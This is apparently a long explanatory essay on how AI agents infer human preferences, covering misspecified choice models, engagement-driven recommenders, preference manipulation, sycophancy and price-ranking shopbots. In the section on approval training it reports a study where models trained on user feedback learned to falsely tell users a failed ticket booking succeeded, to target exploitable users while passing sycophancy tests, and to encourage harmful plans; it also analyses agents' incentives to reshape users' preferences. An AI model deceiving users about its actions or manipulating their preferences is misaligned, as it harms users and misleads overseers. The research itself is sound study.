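Suppose a traveller values an hour at £24 but gives travel time only half its proper weight when booking, because they pay immediately and the journey is weeks away. They will choose like someone who values an hour at £12, and will usually book A, although C is £72 better for them. An agent that allows only for random mistakes will conclude that *w* is about 12. Because its model of the traveller is misspecified, each further booking will make it more certain of this wrong value.

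*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far a person can depart from the assumed model before an agent with unlimited data goes wrong. If the agent assumes that people always act optimally, no departure is safe. With the Boltzmann model, much larger departures can be safe, depending on what the agent needs to learn. If it only needs to find the best behaviour in the environment where it learned, it will succeed with anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. The traveller who books weeks ahead fails this condition. If the agent needs to rank all the alternatives correctly, the only safe error is a wrong β, which stretches or shrinks the whole utility scale.

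The worst results come from errors about how people discount the future and about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour identically. They prove that if the agent assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate for its user, the distance between the reward function it infers and the user's true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. Two functions that far apart are almost unrelated. The same holds if the agent is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

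Suppose a traveller enjoys arriving at the northern hub as much as receiving £9,900, and dislikes leaving it as much as losing £10,000. If they discount each later step by 1%, the departure counts for £9,900 and the two feelings cancel out, so they choose a route as if the hub were neutral. An agent that assumes no discounting concludes that the hub is neutral, but without discounting the two feelings add up to a loss of £100. That loss is enough to send someone who values an hour at £25 through the southern hub instead. Stronger feelings would make the error larger, with no upper limit.

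Nobody has this kind of preference about an airport, and an agent that weighs only price and time couldn't represent it. Skalse and Abate accept that considering fewer possible reward functions may remove the worst cases, but the true reward function must then be among those considered.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too prove that a tiny departure from the assumed model can cause an enormous error, but their proof relies on a person who departs from the model in exactly the actions that the agent happened to observe. They also prove that, for people who meet certain conditions, the expected error is at most proportional to the average gap between the real and assumed behaviour. The main condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. Small gaps didn't produce large errors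 in their experiments, which used small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with both simulated biases and data from human players.

Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows how often the condition holds, and that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function. They also object to Hong and colleagues' error measure, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which brings the two problems together, again finds that none of the standard choice models can guarantee a good result after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour.

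The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Skalse and Abate ask what an agent can guarantee and Hong and colleagues ask what usually happens. For a flight agent that learns two or three weights, Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result seems the better guide. But the error is proportional to the gap between the model and the traveller's actual behaviour, and that gap is large for a traveller who gives the hours half their weight.

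In experiments with simulated people, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared agents that knew what kind of mistakes a person made with agents that used the Boltzmann model for everyone. Using the wrong model harmed the agents' inferences far more than the mistakes themselves did, and some mistakes helped agents that knew about them. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a distant one. An agent using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

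An agent can also infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options a person had, for example if it doesn't know that flight A had already sold out. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such mistakes, which Skalse and Abate describe as catastrophic in some cases.

Sometimes a person can't rank their options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. Suppose one flight gets a traveller home for a birthday and another gets them to a sick friend, and they pick each about half the time. The traveller might be just as torn if one flight became £100 cheaper, but the Boltzmann model implies that the flights are equally good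 and that the discount would decide the choice. Benavoli and colleagues want agents to allow for incomparable options, which could be as simple as letting people answer "I can't choose".

### How language models interpret people

A flight agent built on a language model may have no explicit choice model. It infers the traveller's preferences from the booking history, using whatever it learned about people in training.

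In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these views with 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people were.

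They also tested the reverse task, which a flight agent faces. The models saw which of several sets of objects a person had picked and inferred what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes rational choice, and at 0.97 with people's inferences. People tend to assume that others choose rationally, though they often don't themselves. So if an agent mistakes a careless click on C for a considered choice, a person checking its work may well agree with it. This weakens the case for using human agreement as the standard, as Evans and colleagues did.

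Language models may also infer preferences that people do not have. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are no evidence that people like Tenits, because the larger sum was worth more. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. Both leaned towards the currency that people had supposedly preferred. The experiment measured the models' own choices, so it is only indirect evidence of how they interpret people's choices. But an agent that reasoned this way might see a traveller choose a £90 flight over an identical one at £95 and wrongly infer that the traveller prefers the cheaper flight's airline.

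All these models are well behind the current ones, and the newer evidence is less direct. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the leading reasoning models make nearly rational choices between gambles. In one comparison, a fitted parameter that works like β was 7 for people and at least 460 for GPT-5.1. If a model like that assumes the traveller behaves as it does, it will infer far too much from a single booking. It may have learned enough about human error to avoid this mistake, but the study didn't test how the models interpret people's choices.

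## When the agent changes the choices it learns from

An agent that acts on what it has inferred affects the choices it sees next. It guesses what the traveller wants, uses the guess to decide which flights to show, and treats the next booking as new evidence. If the flights it showed influenced the booking, the agent is partly learning from its own guess.

Suppose the traveller values an hour at £15, which makes B their best flight. Half the time they book the first flight listed without looking further, and otherwise they compare the flights and choose as the Boltzmann model with β = 0.05 predicts. The agent doesn't know that they sometimes skip the comparison. If an early guess leads it to list C first, the traveller books C about 64% of the time, though they would book it only 27% of the time if they always compared. Of the agent's three values of *w*, £25 fits those bookings best, so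 the agent grows surer of £25 and keeps listing C first. If it had started by listing A first, it could have become just as sure of £5.

The traveller's preferences never changed in this example, so the agent could escape the loop by shuffling the results now and then. The loop is harder to escape if the agent measures success by the wrong quantity or changes what the traveller wants.

### Engagement in place of utility

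Social media platforms run this loop on a large scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that about 42 million daily users of Twitter (now X) write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred of them. A goal like "keep people entertained" is too vague to rank posts by, so platforms use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the user's utility. The usual proxy is engagement, which covers clicks, likes, replies and time spent.

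Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this can go wrong even on a platform run only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and views items one after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive system, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It gets a value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. For each item viewed, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

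On average, the reflective system stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items, and each is worth *v* − *W*. The user then wants to leave but can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive system. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W* and with no benefit. So

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective system predicts all this, and the user stays away if the expected utility is negative. Here are some results with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

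| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The platform can lengthen sessions from five items to eight either by making its content more compulsive or by keeping it interesting for longer. The first change lowers the user's utility by 3 units and the second raises it by 3, but the platform can't distinguish them from session lengths alone. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, engagement rises until *p* passes five-sixths, and then the user abruptly quits.

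Compulsive content can benefit the user if items also become more valuable as they become more compulsive. If *v* = 2 + *p*, for example, utility rises until *p* is about 0.55 and sessions last about six items. Engagement keeps rising to more than 14 items, by which point the user's utility from the visit has fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption, though many people who have stayed up late scrolling would accept it. Under a similar assumption, Milli proved that an agent that ignores temptation can't work out from people's choices what they want on reflection. It can learn this by asking which sets of options they would rather face, provided they can foresee their own temptation. For example, if someone says they prefer a house without potato chips, the agent can learn that they would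 rather not eat them, which it couldn't learn from watching them snack.

### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 test of how well engagement matched what 806 Twitter users said they wanted. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and, for each tweet, answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

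The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the most recent tweets varied among themselves.

| What the researchers measured | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Authors' hostility to their political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger readers felt | +0.27 |
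| Readers' opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with their answers. But across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so engagement was a weak but not useless proxy for what they said they wanted.

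The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less partisan, and less angry, sad and anxious than those Twitter had picked.

This ranking was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People who choose their own reading may therefore see more of what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

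The third timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit captured a single moment, so it couldn't show a feedback loop developing.

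*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how such a loop might work. The researchers compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the ranking tended to promote values that conflicted with theirs (−0.15). A replication found the same mismatch for Democrats, but a slight match for Republicans.

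Likes and reposts fitted people's values well, but replies didn't, probably because people often reply in order to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies angrily to a post, the ranking may therefore treat the reply as strong interest and show them more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this happens, and they have little evidence on replies, which made up fewer than one in ten of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded from 149 people.

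### When preferences change as well

In these studies, the agent misjudges preferences that stay fixed. An agent that can change its user's preferences has a deeper problem, because it's unclear which preferences it should satisfy.

A traveller who values an hour at £25 gets a utility of −285 from C, their best flight. If a few articles on the pleasures of slow travel persuaded them that their time was worth nothing, they would get −90 from A. An agent that maximises the traveller's utility as measured on the day of the flight should therefore send the articles, because −90 is higher than −285. But by the traveller's original preferences, A is worth −365, so the agent has left them £80 worse off. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that recommender systems have the same incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

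Some evidence suggests that using AI changes what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people used an AI daily for a month. The share who would choose a human for sharing personal matters fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among those assigned to personal conversations, it fell further, from 82.6% to 72.3%. Other preferences seem more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged some to agree.

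*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as dependent on their state of mind, which the agent can alter. If one way of acting is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, it is clear how the agent should act. Otherwise the agent has to favour some of the person's possible preferences over others.

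In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates each showing at −100, but would rate each one at +100 after becoming a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which ratings count, and find a fault in every one.

If the agent follows Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone, which seems right. But if Bob had already believed in conspiracy theories when they met, the agent would keep feeding them to him, and would pull him back in if he lost interest. This rule locks in whatever the person wanted at the start. It can even make an agent change someone for the worse. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

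If each moment is judged by the preferences Bob has at that moment, the agent loses 100 by showing him the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 from each one after that. If it plans for three or more steps, it therefore changes his preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement follow roughly this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

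Judging outcomes by Bob's final preferences has some appeal, because people often understand what they want better afterwards. But this rule ignores all his earlier objections, so the agent may do anything to him as long as he ends up approving. Even a single step is enough to make changing his preferences worthwhile for the agent. Training on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

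A designer could instead approve one set of preferences, such as those the person would have without biases. Someone then has to decide which set is right, and the person's behaviour can't determine that. Derek's case shows that an agent can also serve an approved preference in a way that destroys it.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious kind of approval. The agent may influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the agent doing nothing. Finding the traveller the same flight at a lower fare passes this test, but sending the articles on slow travel fails it. The objection is that the test often leaves the agent no option but to do nothing, as it does with Bob.

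Making the agent plan only one step ahead does not reliably help either. It removes the incentive to convert Bob under the current-preferences rule, but it encourages the agent to use clickbait to get a click today. An agent that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait because it later loses the user's trust.

### Language models trained on approval

A developer who trains a language model on its users' ratings uses approval as a proxy for helpfulness, and the model can influence that approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models and simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In other tasks,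 it learned to encourage harmful plans when users wanted encouragement.

In one of these tasks, the model learned such behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified those users from what it knew about them and treated the others properly. Standard tests for flattery showed no change. When the researchers used a second model to remove bad examples from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead. No real people took part, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does.

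Researchers have since concentrated on a milder fault, sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. OpenAI, for example, withdrew updates that made its models too flattering (*Position*, 2026).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse. The idealised version of this training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × its reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β pushes the training harder towards high rewards. Sycophancy increases exactly when the multiplier is larger, on average, for answers that agree with a false belief than for answers that correct it.

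Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's mistakes 20% of the time, and agreeing is rated one point higher than correcting them. Training with β = 1 raises the rate to about 40%, and with β = 2, to about 65%. A small bias in the ratings can therefore produce a large bias in the model. But a model that never agreed with mistakes before training wouldn't start, because training multiplies the initial probability, which is zero.

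*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in three collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for answers that validate the user. In the collection with the strongest preference, raters chose the more validating answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it was harmless. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one collection clearly favoured validation, while those in another slightly favoured correction.

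Much of the sycophancy also seems to come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Training on preferences raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

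*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces two kinds of sycophancy to different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so if a professor had suggested it. But they mostly kept their own answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every version trained further as an assistant gave way more often.

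Approval training therefore causes sycophancy, but it is probably not the main cause in these open models. But these studies looked at standard training recipes. A company that continually retrained its model on users' own ratings would be closer to the conditions Williams and colleagues simulated.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, with no extra training. A flight agent builds up such a profile as it learns about a traveller. The better it knows them, the more readily it may agree that a two-hour connection in an unfamiliar airport will be fine.

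### When influence is a service

People often want to be influenced. They pay teachers to give them new interests and ask friends what to read. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the main purpose of some AI systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

Suppose a traveller has always taken A and thinks an hour is worth £5. The agent persuades them to try C once. They arrive rested, enjoy the evening, and decide that an hour is worth £25. C was £80 worse than A by their old preferences and is £80 better by their new ones. Most people would call this good advice but would call the articles on slow travel manipulation, although in both cases the agent persuaded the traveller to take a flight that was £80 worse by their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose numbers could also describe influence that looks desirable. If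 the agent had introduced him to opera instead of conspiracy theories, few people would object that he hadn't liked opera at first.

An agent that avoided all influence would also fail people who haven't formed a preference yet, like the beginner buying hiking boots. It would show the traveller option A forever and treat each booking of it as further evidence that they don't mind eleven-hour journeys.

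*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. The limit depends on what you compare the system with. In many settings, the comparison is with an agent that intervenes as little as possible, but in education it might be with a human tutor, who changes pupils a great deal. Such a limit would slow good influence as well as bad, but it would give the person more time to notice the change and object while they still hold some of their old preferences.

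## Designer assumptions and the price comparison site

An agent can also act for someone without learning anything about them, if its designer decides in advance what every user wants. The best-known example is the price comparison site's rule that the cheapest offer is the best. Online sellers have been subject to this rule since 1995, long enough for economists and regulators to measure some of its effects.

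### Agents that considered only price

In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, the first shopping agent, or shopbot. It compared the prices of music CDs at online stores and listed the cheapest first. *Adaptive Assistants for Customized E-Shopping* (Menczer, Street and Monge, 2002) reports that some stores blocked BargainFinder because they didn't want to compete on price, and that BargainFinder then closed.

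Kasbah (Chavez and Maes, 1996) could decide to buy as well as compare. *Designing a Better Shopbot* (Montgomery, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2001) points out that Kasbah's utility function included only price, and that it bought whenever the price fell below a threshold. A flight agent built that way would have *w* fixed at zero. Assuming that only price matters is more reasonable for CDs, since an album is the same at every store.

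Price is also practical to use because every seller publishes it in a form a program can compare. A rival agent, PersonaLogic, let users describe their tastes in a profile and looked for matching products, but it worked only if sellers disclosed their products' features in a suitable format. AOL bought the company in 1998, and the technology disappeared.

Montgomery and colleagues wanted shopbots to evaluate offers on more than price. They describe a shopper who looked for a Tom Clancy novel on the site Dealtime in October 2001, waited 30 seconds and received 57 offers, priced from $16.45 to $40.22. The cheapest was not necessarily the best, because buyers also care about delivery and which store they buy from. Their utility function weights several attributes, including price, tax, shipping time and the store's name, and adds them up, so faster delivery can make up for a higher price at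 Amazon. They also add a random term for whatever the agent can't predict, with a distribution that leads to the Boltzmann model.

Montgomery and colleagues also subtracted utility for the time spent waiting for results and the effort of reading them. Counting both, a shopper could do better by going straight to a favourite store than by using a shopbot that searched every store and showed every offer. Their improved shopbot would search only the stores likely to have good offers, stop waiting for slow ones, and show a short list sorted by utility. This design still needs weights for the attributes. Montgomery and colleagues thought a shopbot should estimate these weights separately for each customer, though they didn't do so themselves.

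### What buyers paid extra for

Books are a good test of the price rule because any two new copies of a book are the same. Smith and Brynjolfsson (2001), in *Consumer Decision‐making at an Internet Shopbot*, studied 20,268 people who used a shopbot to choose among 33 booksellers over 69 days. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brands Still Matter, Even for Shopbots*, which reports on an earlier version of the research, 51% did not take the cheapest offer, whereas nearly all would have if only price mattered to them.

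The three best-known booksellers had a $1.72 price advantage over lesser-known ones in direct price comparisons, so a famous name was worth $1.72 to buyers in the same sense that an hour is worth *w* to the traveller. Buyers would pay 3.1% more for a well-known brand and 6.8% more for a store they had used before.

Smith and Brynjolfsson conclude that buyers were paying for reliability. A listing can promise delivery within three days, but buyers have little recourse if the parcel arrives late, so they judge that risk by the store's reputation. Suppose a lost parcel would cost a buyer $20 in money and trouble. Paying an extra $1.72 is then worthwhile if the better-known store reduces the risk of loss by at least 8.6 percentage points. That is a big reduction, so some buyers may also have been paying for familiarity or to avoid retyping their address, and their choices alone aren't enough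 to distinguish these motives.

The price rule therefore made the wrong choice for about half of these buyers, but the mistakes cost little. A 6.8% premium on a $20 book is $1.36. Counting only the value buyers placed on the store's name, an agent that always bought the cheapest copy would typically have cost its user a dollar or two at most. The loss could be larger for other shoppers, because shopbot users care more about price than online shoppers in general do. It could also be much larger for products that differ in more than the seller's name, such as flights.

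### When sellers respond to the ranking

Insurers can change their policies, unlike the booksellers in the study, who couldn't change the books. A site that ranks policies by price therefore gives insurers a reason to offer less cover. This matters in the UK, where comparison sites sold about a third of the 26.6 million private motor policies written in 2013.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurance sales there, looked for such problems at 14 sites that handled over 90% of this trade. Its *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* (2014) found that the sites showed price more prominently than cover. Some buyers believed that basic policies offered much the same cover at any price. The regulator concluded that many people were buying the cheapest policy even when it might not suit them, and that the focus on price encouraged insurers to remove features to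 reach the top of the list.

Users also mistook the designers' assumptions for advice. Some sites offered to have the "top provider" contact the user, when the top provider was just the cheapest. Because the sites asked so many personal questions, some people thought the results had been chosen to suit their needs. Others trusted the amount a site had filled in for the excess (the first part of a claim, which the policyholder pays) because they assumed it was the right level for them. An agent that later studied these purchases could easily mistake the site's default for the buyer's preference.

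Three years later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether comparison sites had "hollowed out" products, meaning that an undue focus on price had lowered their quality. Its *Digital comparison tools market study* (2017) distinguishes hollowing out from unbundling, in which a seller turns part of a product into an optional extra. For example, many home insurers used to cover accidental damage to televisions as standard and now charge extra for it. Unbundling can be good for buyers who don't want the cover, provided they can see what they are getting.

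Plenty of evidence showed that buyers concentrate on the top of the list. On two sites, 65% and 76% of home insurance buyers chose one of the first five insurers listed, and 41% of recent users of comparison sites had neither re-sorted nor filtered their results. But the Competition and Markets Authority also found that a large majority of users compared other features as well as price. On one site, some home insurers further down the top five turned a larger share of their visitors into customers than the first-placed insurer did. However, Actuarial Post's *Comment on CMA report into price comparison websites* describes an AA survey of over 16,000 drivers in which 37% said they always bought the cheapest policy they could.

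To see whether policies had become worse, the regulator compared customers who bought through comparison sites with those who bought directly from an insurer. About the same proportion of claimants in each group received nothing, which the regulator took as a sign that policies bought through the sites were no less suitable. It concluded that the evidence didn't suggest harmful hollowing out in general, but it thought the risk remained and that sites should display better measures of quality.

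It also found that the sites were mostly good for consumers. They save people time and make suppliers compete harder on price and quality. Their commissions are lower than what many suppliers spend to attract a customer directly, which is likely to reduce prices.

The regulator was less satisfied with how sites handled excesses. Buyers on comparison sites chose higher voluntary excesses than those who bought directly. One site set the default at £250, while one insurer's own website set it at £200. The evidence couldn't show whether the defaults caused the difference, since people who use comparison sites may be more willing to accept a high excess in return for a low price.

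Fairer Finance (2017), a consumer group, objected to the main test. If insurers had removed features from all their policies, including those they sold directly, both groups of customers would be equally badly off and comparing them would not reveal the loss. The proper test is how policies have changed over time. The regulator's main evidence on this was a claim by Defaqto, a firm that rates insurance policies, that quality had improved and more policies were earning four or five stars.

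Defaqto's evidence counts against hollowing out, but star ratings can create the same problem as prices. One insurer told the regulator that companies design their cover to achieve a particular score and may cut whatever the score doesn't measure. If so, ratings could rise while unrated parts of the cover got worse. But the insurers who complained of declining quality offered no evidence for it. The regulator's conclusion is therefore a fair summary of weak evidence, but it doesn't prove that ranking by price does no harm.

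The official follow-up consisted mostly of plans. The regulator had asked the Financial Conduct Authority to investigate excesses. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Digital Comparison Tools Market Study* (2016), a web page with updates to 2018, records that the authority was then considering its strategy for supervising comparison sites. More recently the DCA, which represents the sites, has asked Parliament to regulate AI tools that help people buy insurance. Its members would be competing with those tools, which it argues could undo the benefits of comparison if left unregulated.

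### What happens to an omitted attribute

Sellers could exploit a flight agent in the same way. Suppose an airline notices that agents buy the cheapest flight, and adds a flight D that costs £80 and takes 20 hours, which is £10 cheaper but nine hours longer than the previous cheapest flight. An agent that ranks by price buys D. For the traveller who values an hour at £25, D has a utility of −580 and C has a utility of −285, so the agent's choice now leaves them £295 worse off than C would, instead of £80.

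The new flight also makes the price rule wrong for many more people. When A was the cheapest flight, the rule was right for anyone who valued an hour at less than £12.50. With D available, it is right only for people who value an hour at less than about £1.11.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that losses of this kind can grow without limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer gives the agent an objective that includes some of the attributes but not all. The agent then keeps improving the attributes in its objective for as long as it can.

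The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the process would not have settled.

The lowest possible value may be tolerable, however. The second result gives the conditions under which it isn't. Choose any level of utility, however low. The agent will eventually push the person below that level if two conditions hold:

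- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can become bad enough.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. If it fails, an agent could pursue some incomplete objective forever while repeatedly returning the person to a reasonable level of utility.

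In the flight example, fares can't fall below zero but journeys can always get longer, so both conditions hold. A 60-hour flight for £70 would raise the loss to £1,285. If the site didn't list any flight over 20 hours, the second condition would fail. The loss could then never exceed £305 while A was still on sale, because the agent would never pay more than £90. The first condition would fail if airlines took £30 off the fare for every extra hour, even once they were paying people to fly. A traveller with *w* = 25 would then gain £5 from each extra hour.

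Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds under fairly ordinary assumptions. The main one is diminishing returns, meaning that the more there is of an attribute, the less a further increase is worth compared with what must be given up to get it. They illustrate this with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility rises at first and later falls, whichever two of these four the objective includes, so good early results are poor evidence that an incomplete objective is safe.

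The theorem describes an agent that can change the world, whereas a comparison site only sorts a list, and the sellers change the products on it. But sellers don't push the omitted attributes to their limits if enough buyers look beyond the first result, and many do. The law also sets a minimum for some attributes, such as requiring every motor policy to cover injuries to other people. These protections may be why the Competition and Markets Authority found no general harm, even though the incentive that the theorem describes was present. An agent that automatically buys the cheapest policy would remove the protection that comes from buyers looking beyond the first result.

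One remedy is to make the agent optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites the theorem as an example of work on limiting optimisation power. An agent that searched only a few well-known airlines might never find flight D, which would leave its user better off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The first is to let the agent improve the attributes in its objective only while keeping the omitted ones unchanged. A flight agent could start from a journey of a given length and look for a cheaper flight that takes no longer. Any saving then leaves the traveller better off. But the designer may not know which attributes the objective has left out, so the agent has to avoid side effects that nobody has listed.

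The second remedy is to let the person revise the objective regularly, each time giving the agent the attributes that matter most to them at that moment. This guarantees an improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the agent might waste resources, the person can't be sure of doing better than switching it off at once. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. A traveller using a flight agent, for example, might see D in the basket, object to the 20 hours, and have the agent take time into account from then on.

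### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent might also work out for itself that its objective is incomplete. Jeon and colleagues' suggestion that agents treat a designer's objective as evidence builds on an earlier method from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). That method starts from the observation that designers test an objective on the cases they have in mind, so the objective is good evidence about what they want in those cases but may be no evidence about what they want in others.

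The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good behaviour in the test cases. As a formula,

P(objective given *u*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility, under *u*, of what the agent does in the test cases when it follows the objective)

where *u* is the utility function the designer really has in mind and β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The agent combines this with a prior to get probabilities for *u*. It needs to know which test cases the designer used. It also needs to know which other objectives the designer could have written, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit.

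Suppose the designer of the flight agent could have written any of three rules: book the cheapest flight, book the fastest, or book the one with the lowest total when each hour of travel counts as £15. The designer wrote the first. The agent starts with equal probabilities for *w* = 5, 15 and 25, and uses β = 0.05 per pound.

| Flights the designer tested | Average *w* after seeing the rule "cheapest" | Flight booked from A, B, C and D |
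|---|---|---|
| Several flights, all three hours long | £15 | B |
| A, B and C | About £7.80 | A |

If every test flight took three hours, "cheapest" was a sensible rule for any *w*, so the agent keeps its prior. If the designer tested the rule on A, B and C and was satisfied when the agent booked A, a low *w* becomes much more likely. The agent doesn't buy the 20-hour flight in either case, although it would if it followed the rule literally.

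Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world. A designer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she forgets to penalise it. A lava penalty wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps, so the robot can't tell whether Alice would mind if it drove through lava. On new maps that were 5% lava, a robot that took this uncertainty into account avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed Alice's objective literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when Alice based her objective on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was easily drawn to lava that the program had misclassified as a target. The other robot's inference became harder because it considered only utility functions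 that were weighted sums of the raw sensor readings, and the classifications didn't have that form.

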